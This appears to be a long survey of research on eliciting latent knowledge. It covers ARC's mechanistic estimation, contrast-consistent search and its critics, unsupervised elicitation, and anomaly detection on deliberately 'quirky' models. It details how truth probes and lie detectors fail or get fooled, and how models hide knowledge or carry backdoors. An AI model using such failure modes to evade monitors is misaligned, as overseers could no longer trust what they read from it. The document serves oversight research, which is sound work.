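The conjecture is very broad. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* notes that, if true, it would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

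A good explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. In this version, a training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into parameters $\theta = T(s)$, and the principle is that there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi = E(s)$, in at most a constant multiple of the time $T$ takes. The error bound is the same, except that it also averages over seeds. $E$ is meant to follow the training and record structure as it forms. Even if this doubled the compute needed for training, ARC would consider it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

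This version avoids the problem of backdoors that no efficient inspection can reveal, because $E$ can observe the backdoor being inserted. The estimator doesn't have to verify the claims in $\pi$, which ARC thinks is acceptable because the guarantee covers the whole procedure that produced $\pi$. But this version is much less helpful to someone who has only the finished weights and no record of the training.

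### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling already meets the bounds on time and error, at least on average, so much of the difficulty comes from requiring the estimator to be mechanistic. A mechanistic estimator must reason deductively, in ARC's earlier sense, and can't assume that untested inputs resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose $\pi$ contains only a simple argument that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on a hundred of the $2^n$ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time.

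A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, which is about 0.0001 for $n = 20$. If the network outputs 1 for every input, this estimate is far too low until $\pi$ includes a reason for that behaviour. ARC believes that a short reason would always exist, which is close to the no-coincidence principle.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic algorithm shouldn't use random or pseudorandom samples, though ARC says this isn't entirely correct. Hilton said ARC's researchers can confidently classify most cases but can't yet state a test that anyone else could apply. Researchers can measure whether an algorithm is fast and accurate, but they need ARC to judge whether it is mechanistic. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the MSP in full generality.

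### From one unit to a wide network

The advantage of calculation is easy to see for a single ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(z, 0)$. If $z$ is a standard normal variable, the average output is

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

The error in estimating this by sampling depends on how much the output varies. The output's mean square is $1/2$, so its variance is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$, and the standard error after $N$ samples is $\sqrt{0.341/N}$. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 340,000 samples, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

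The same calculation is exact for a network with one hidden layer and normal inputs, because each hidden unit receives a weighted sum of normal variables, which is also normal. Units in a second hidden layer receive sums of ReLU outputs, which aren't normal. But if the network is wide and its weights are random, each sum is close to normal because it has many weakly related terms.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* builds on this fact. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. The paper's method refines cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 technique for tracking means, covariances and higher-order interactions through a computation.

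The version that stops at covariances starts with the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the inputs. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ changes them to $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^\top$. At each ReLU, the algorithm treats the incoming value as normally distributed and calculates the new mean and variance by integrals like the one above. It multiplies the covariance between two different units by the average slope of each unit's activation function. A ReLU whose input averages zero has slope 0 half the time and slope 1 otherwise, so the covariance between two such units falls to a quarter of its previous value.

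This shortcut is accurate when correlations are small. In a network of width 256, they are typically around $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$, and the shortcut is about 2% off. The shortcut would give 0.25 for a unit's covariance with itself, but the true variance is 0.341, so the algorithm calculates variances separately. When ARC removed this correction and a similar one for higher orders, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

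More accurate versions track cumulants up to some order $K$, and their mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ for a network of width $n$. For $K \geq 3$, storing the cumulants more compactly makes the algorithm about $n$ times faster. The main theorem is that, for a fixed number of layers, this faster algorithm reaches a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

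The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and independent, normally distributed weights with variance $2/n$. It requires $\varepsilon^2$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though ARC believes more work would remove this restriction. The theorem concerns averages over random networks as the width grows, so it guarantees nothing about any particular width.

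ARC tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers the factor was around 10 to 100, and with eight the algorithm did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, which ARC attributes to its code, which it did not seriously try to optimise.

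Cumulant propagation's main weakness is depth. ARC conjectures that with $L$ hidden layers the error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. Raising $K$ by one takes about $n$ times as much computation. The same increase in computation would divide sampling's error by $n$, but it would divide cumulant propagation's error by only $n/L$ if that error grows with depth as the conjecture allows. For $n = 256$, $n/L$ is 64 with four layers and 8 with 32 layers. This comparison is rough because the constants also matter, but it explains why cumulant propagation easily beats sampling on shallow networks and loses to it on deep ones.

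ARC also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than $1/5{,}695$, its relative error was below 30%, while sampling did worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm outperformed the alternatives down to about two in a hundred million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero. This is encouraging for LPE, though the algorithm is still very far from handling probabilities as small as $10^{-18}$.

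Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also train a network on them directly. ARC did this with a small network that learned to imitate a random one twice as wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the guarantees hold for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors tend to cancel out over many training steps, while a calculation can repeat the same error at every step.

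### Networks that have learned something

A random network has no learned structure to explain, so the wide-network result needs no explanation $\pi$ and does not test the harder half of the MSP. The same is true of several other problems ARC has worked on. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction $x$ has a non-negative dot product with each of $k$ random vectors, which is the chance that every ReLU in a random layer is on. If these $k$ events were independent, the answer would be $2^{-k}$, but they usually are not, because the vectors are not quite orthogonal.

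ARC's algorithm processes the vectors one at a time. After each step, it keeps the best low-degree polynomial approximation to the function that is 1 when all the conditions so far hold and 0 otherwise. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. A generalisation estimates the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. It also estimates the permanent of a random matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s, which is like the determinant but with no minus signs in the formula. ARC now groups such problems together as expectations of random products.

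The first case with real training is a network with a very wide hidden layer of random weights and output weights trained by gradient descent. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the trained weights may make some high-order interactions larger than the low-order ones the method tracks. Instead, ARC approximates the network by a polynomial and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the explanation $\pi$. It believes an algorithm can learn these coefficients as the network trains.

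The estimator must then sum an infinite series of combinations of the coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were large but not enormous. Even a full solution would cover only a narrow class of networks, though the estimator would make substantial use of $\pi$.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the overall plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training, so that the explanation always identifies which higher-order interactions have become important. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

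One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This amounts to compressing the network. ARC doubts that the idea works as stated, because a network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The useful structure might then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

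The difficulty appears even in tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The random network with four hidden layers of width 256 has 327,680 weights, but ARC can estimate its average output very well. Fully understanding a model is a higher standard than estimating one average, but the contrast suggests that the main obstacle is what training adds, not size.

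ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding huge ones. Fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters should probably become easy before researchers can do the same for models with billions.

### A public contest on deep random networks

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public contest on the base case. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for algorithms that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate its average output within a limited number of arithmetic operations. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, about the depth where sampling starts to beat ARC's own methods. According to the blogger jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, the first phase has 32 layers and $50,000 in prizes,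 out of more than $150,000 over two phases. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, this setting is much harder for cumulant propagation.

A measurable target also suits AI assistance. ARC thinks it can now make progress on some of its core problems by repeatedly improving a score, and it encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked. It was less sure that it would learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI, so it planned a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea explained in a technical report. It also warned that the tool for counting operations was easy to cheat, for example by altering the counts in memory. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* offers $500 to $5,000 for community contributions, such as feedback on the tool, and promises to rescore earlier entries if the counting rules change significantly.

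Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, as they do for wide, shallow networks. If the best entries relied on sampling, that would count against ARC's expectation in the simplest setting it has. It wouldn't refute the MSP, since a better mechanistic algorithm might still exist.

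## Unsupervised truth probes and their critics

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers tried to read knowledge from the activations of existing language models. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. A probe that learns from human labels has the same problem as ARC's reporter, because people can't correctly label the cases that would fool them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels.

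Burns and colleagues' idea was that truth has a structure that few other features in a model share. A clear question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer, so they looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation always get opposite values. ARC's 2021 penalty on inconsistency was more demanding, since it compared answers across many different plans. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues wanted to make progress on the models of the time.

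### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions and a trained language model, whose weights it does not change. It turns each question $q$ into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It then runs the model on both texts and records the activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, normally at the last token.

The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Normalization in CCS is meant to remove the first difference. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes whatever the word "Yes" or "No" always adds to the activations. The difference between true and false texts should remain, because each group contains both.

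The probe then turns each normalized activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gradient descent chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The two should add up to 1, so the first term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The second term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, because a fully confident probe would give one answer a probability of 0. The total is 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85. Without the second term, a probe could get zero loss by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

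The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every question wrong can be just as consistent as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. They also described a way to settle this without labels.

### Early results

The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. These are the averages over five of the models, leaving out one that had trained on nine of the ten datasets:

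| Method | Accuracy | Variation across wordings of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model, with "yes" and "no" balanced | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of the pairs | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate than prompting and about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so CCS wasn't just learning a quirk of each dataset.

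The result most relevant to ELK came from misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes while still representing the correct answer internally. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of ordinary prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would want from a method meant to detect a model's knowledge independently of its output.

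However, the prompts substantially misled only one of the six models, UnifiedQA. Huben (2022) pointed out in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* that the test therefore provides little evidence about whether CCS is robust. Burns and colleagues also noticed that the models behaved much the same when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA only because it was unusual. The probe also held up only in the part of the network that reads the input. In the part that writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively lie.

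### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no feature $h(q)$ of a question, such as whether the question mentions a fruit, one can define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. With the fruit feature, the probe achieves this perfect loss by answering "yes" exactly when the question mentions a fruit.

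A second theorem covers imperfect probes. With a small correction to the loss, replacing each $p$ with $1 - p$ on any chosen set of questions reverses a probe's answers there without changing its loss. The correction is needed because the original confidence term gives a lower loss to low probabilities for no good reason. In the example above, reversing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

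These theorems prove that bad probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that gradient descent will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With the language model Chinchilla-70B, CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

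In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This looks a lot like a human simulator, but the prompt included the claim that everyone always copies Alice's answers and ended with "I think it is", so repeating her opinion is arguably the right way to complete the text. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs and could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

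In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't state her opinion on the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while doing well on every other topic. The other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer. The prompt's wording mattered even when it didn't describe a character. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose when the prompt asked the model to take each question literally. Nobody has a principled way to decide which wording brings out what the model knows.

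Farquhar and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. They argued that consistency alone can never be enough to identify truth. The argument seems right to me only if "consistency" means logical consistency among answers, but that is the only kind CCS uses.

 A carefully edited novel is consistent in this sense too.

### What the loss contributes

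The CCS loss may not matter much. In the table above, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, did almost as well as CCS when applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair. Scott Emmons drew attention to this in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues agreed after finding that CCS and PCA usually give the same answers. On this view, CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

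Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why the two methods behave alike. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA maximises this variance, so it rewards roughly what CCS rewards.

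In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), alignment researcher Fabien Roger compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so the fair baseline for CCS is often 75%, not 50%. A CCS co-author replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

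Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, forcing each to use a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, an idea from Nora Belrose. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. With UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. This was evidence against Burns's hope that a model would contain only a few truth-like features and that a few extra bits of information would pick out its own beliefs. Combinations of the 20 directions also tend to work, so Roger estimated that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits. Burns replied that the directions might all sort statements into the same true and false groups, in which case it wouldn't matter which one you used.

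Another of Roger's findings, that the CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, is harder to answer. A probe would get a loss of 0.2 by assigning 0.4 to every text. The probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, though their average still pointed to the right answer. So a probe could be accurate without having the consistency that was supposed to make it a truth probe. The reply was that performance on new questions matters less because a method that needs no labels can always be trained on the questions one wants answered.

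Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS worked well, accuracy was 87–100% with the full loss, 81–100% with the confidence term alone, and only 60–70% with the consistency term alone. They attribute this to the many directions in which activations hardly vary. A probe that reads such a direction outputs about 0.5 for every input, which is consistent but useless. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions with more variation.

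But consistency does contribute something. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer, PCA fell to 51–56% on three of the five datasets, while CCS stayed at 92–98%. Emmons's conclusion seems to hold only where truth is the biggest difference between the two texts.

### Repairs

EleutherAI, an open-source research group, wrote its own code for CCS, in what Roger described as an attempt to extend the method radically. Other researchers worked on particular failures of the method.

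Laurito and colleagues started with the "Banana" problem. The word appears in both texts of a pair, but it may still affect the difference between them if the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" text is 3 units above the "negative" text when "Banana" follows, but only 1 unit above it when "Shed" follows. Ordinary normalization subtracts the average difference of 2. This leaves $+1$ for every "Banana" pair and $-1$ for every "Shed" pair, which a probe can use to give confident and consistent answers about the word.

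Their remedy, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalizes each group separately. In the example, it subtracts 3 from one group and 1 from the other, leaving nothing. The difference between true and false texts should remain, because averaging their activations hides which text was true. On prompts with random words, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

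Cluster normalization is useful because it can remove a distraction that nobody knew about. However, Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't help distinguish knowledge from simulated knowledge. They also tried to replicate the anti-capitalist Alice result on three models, but ordinary CCS kept its high accuracy, so the result may depend on the model.

Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on random starting points by using a problem that linear algebra solves exactly. They looked for a direction along which the sum of the two texts' positions is small compared with how much the texts vary along it. The accuracy is similar to that of CCS. The solution also shows how many features differ between the texts of a pair. The pairs did not isolate a single feature in the cases where CCS had been erratic.

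This connects with work on the geometry of truth, which studies how models arrange true and false statements in their activations. Marks and Tegmark had pointed out that truth can be correlated with other features, so the direction that best separates true from false statements may differ from the direction in which an activation must be pushed to make the model treat a false statement as true. Schouten and Bloem also reproduced a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models encode truth together with polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, so a single direction may mix the two.

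### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach. Instead of training a probe on activations, they search for a whole set of labels that fit together according to the model. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. If $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, its score is

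$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label from the others. For 1,000 labels, it is about $-105$ if the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, and about $-511$ if it gives each one 0.6. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

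Trying every set of labels would take far too long. ICM begins with about eight random labels and then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and occasionally if it goes down, though less and less often as the search continues. Finally, the developers train the model on the labels. The accuracies were:

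| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

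ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance at picking which of two poems this person would prefer, since nothing about good poetry suggests that rule.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later examined which parts of ICM were necessary. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. A simple method that feeds the model's own answers back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. Much of ICM's success on these tasks therefore comes from making the task clear to the model.

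They also had trouble reproducing the original results. With settings that the original researchers had confirmed, ICM's labels for choosing between replies reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46%. On TruthfulQA, the check for contradictions used the correct labels. It forced all answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of several harder ones. This probably inflated the 90.9%, though Wen and colleagues had found that removing the check made the results only moderately worse.

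*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour that the pretrained model can easily describe, and argues that a pretrained model is the best available source of such preferences because it has learned from so much data. This is a plausible reason to expect good accuracy on average, but it is less reassuring for ELK. Most of that data is human writing, so the model may also describe a widespread human mistake very easily.

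### Stress tests in 2026

The standard benchmarks are unusually easy for these methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder ones and tests CCS, PCA, methods that feed a model its own answers, and probes trained with labels on a much easier task. The tests used two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024.

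They began by adding distractions to maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation, and less than two with a change of tense. The loss apparently depends on how prominent a feature is in the model. In another test, the prompt asked whether public statements, including some by politicians, were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

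The next problem was unbalanced data. Normalization works best when true and false are about equally common, but someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. If every "Yes" text in the training set is true, subtracting the average "Yes" activation can also remove information about truth. With training sets that were at least 99% safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on a separate, easy task reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Surprisingly, on maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well as usual when every solution in the training set was wrong, and nobody has explained why.

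Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was nearly as confident about the politics as about the maths. Combining many probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled data, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

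These failures would be easy to miss in practice. People would use an unsupervised method because they had no correct answers, so they couldn't check its results.

### The model's beliefs or a person's

None of these methods has a step that separates what the model believes from what a person would believe. A human simulator can reach a low CCS loss because it gives opposite answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question and can be very confident. Its answers also follow a single coherent concept, "what people think", so they can score well under ICM. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs will have much of the structure that truth has.

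The best evidence on the other side comes from the task of guessing bloggers' gender. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time, and ICM got the model to do 20 points better, so its labels can't have just copied what those annotators would say. But the annotators were mostly unsure, unlike the SmartVault's owner, who is confidently wrong. ICM therefore had no strong, shared human mistake to pick up. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose simple methods did nearly as well as ICM, warn that such techniques may fail where a wrong human belief is both consistent and prominent.

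TruthfulQA comes closer, because its questions involve mistakes many people make. But many others know the right answers and have written them down, so a high score could mean that the probe or the labels match what well-informed people believe. We couldn't infer from that score what happens when everyone is wrong.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models role-play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers. They then tested whether eight existing lie-detection probes would flag the falsehoods or track the character's beliefs instead. Many failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

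A decisive test would need questions where the model has learned the truth, people are confidently mistaken, and the researchers still have the right answers. Ordinary benchmarks can't easily supply such questions because their answers come from people. Researchers can get around this by training a model themselves, so that they know in advance what it has learned and when its output will differ from that.

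## Tests on models with known hidden knowledge

In these experiments, researchers build or choose a model whose knowledge they can establish, and arrange for its output to hide or contradict that knowledge. They then test a method for eliciting the knowledge without giving it the right answers to the cases that matter. They use those answers only to score the method.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 45 + 32 = 87, and assumes that the largest city in a region is always its capital.

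A probe trained on Alice's prompts can fit its labels by tracking either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to output. The two match for Alice but not for Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, so the probes had to generalize to a new character and harder questions at once.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A guess gets 0.5. To allow for what the model itself can manage, they reported how much of a gap the probe closes:

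$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

On hard questions, a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling, and a probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53, which is the floor. The best of the other probes scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
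| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with labels | 81% | 68% |
| Trained with labels, on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all the questions | – | 15% |

The point of a method without labels is that it can train on questions nobody can answer, but the last row shows that doing so made contrast-consistent search (CCS) much worse. But CCS rarely ended up predicting the model's output instead of the truth. Probes trained with labels sometimes did, especially in the later layers, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on familiar questions.

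A probe trained with correct labels on the final layer could still detect the truth when Bob was in the prompt, scoring 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's. This is encouraging for ELK because a model might have stopped representing the right answer once it no longer needed to give it. The results depended somewhat on the set-up. When the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, used many different phrasings, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

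### Detecting Bob as an anomaly

Mallen and colleagues also tried a rough form of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), with a statistical fit in place of the explanation that ARC wants. They put the probe outputs from all layers into one list of numbers $x$ for each question, and fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to Alice's easy questions. A new question's score was its Mahalanobis distance,

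$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

which is large when the numbers are untypical, singly or in combination. The best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, without having seen Bob before.

However, every trusted example contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt without it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with sixteen truthful characters and sixteen unreliable ones, and used different names to train and test the detector. With one detector on Mistral 7B, this change improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on other tasks. So part of the 0.95 probably came from recognising a name.

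They then tried many kinds of detector on two models. These are AUROCs averaged over the detectors, for half of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but with Llama they were close to chance on everything else. On some tasks Llama had hardly learned Bob's behaviour, so there was little to detect, but the detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where it had learned the behaviour. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging", because a model could evidently develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. The group gave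 the work a lower priority until somebody had a substantially new idea.

For detectors that use no explanation, changing the statistical rule made little difference. The scores of two rules applied to activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Performance depended on whether the activations for the two sets of characters happened to form separate clusters. No detector did well when the distance between the clusters was small compared with the overall spread. These methods seem to work when unusual reasoning also looks unusual overall, which fits Neyman's objection to naive outlier tests.

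EleutherAI had tried to track the network's mechanism more closely with attribution patching, which estimates how much the final answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced, for instance by its average. A detector can then flag inputs on which the wrong parts of the network affect the answer. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Johnston and colleagues later published averages consistent with this. With the same rule, activations scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, while attributions scored 0.85 and 0.73.

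But in one case, attributions helped much more than the averages suggest. On the task about implication and contradiction, Mistral's activations gave a score of 0.51 and its attributions gave 0.96. Johnston and colleagues found several combinations of task and layer where activations were useless and attributions helped at least modestly, and few where the reverse held. I read this as weak support for ARC's view that it matters which features affect the answer. It doesn't test ARC's proposal, though, because attributions are a list of effects and none of these detectors had an explanation to compare a new input with.

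### The SmartVault in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) contains the closest experimental copy of ARC's diamond story. In its program, a vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector each run a few lines of code, and then three "sensors" check the vault: one for its greatest shine, one for its greatest hardness, and one for whether the word "Diamond" appears when the vault is printed.

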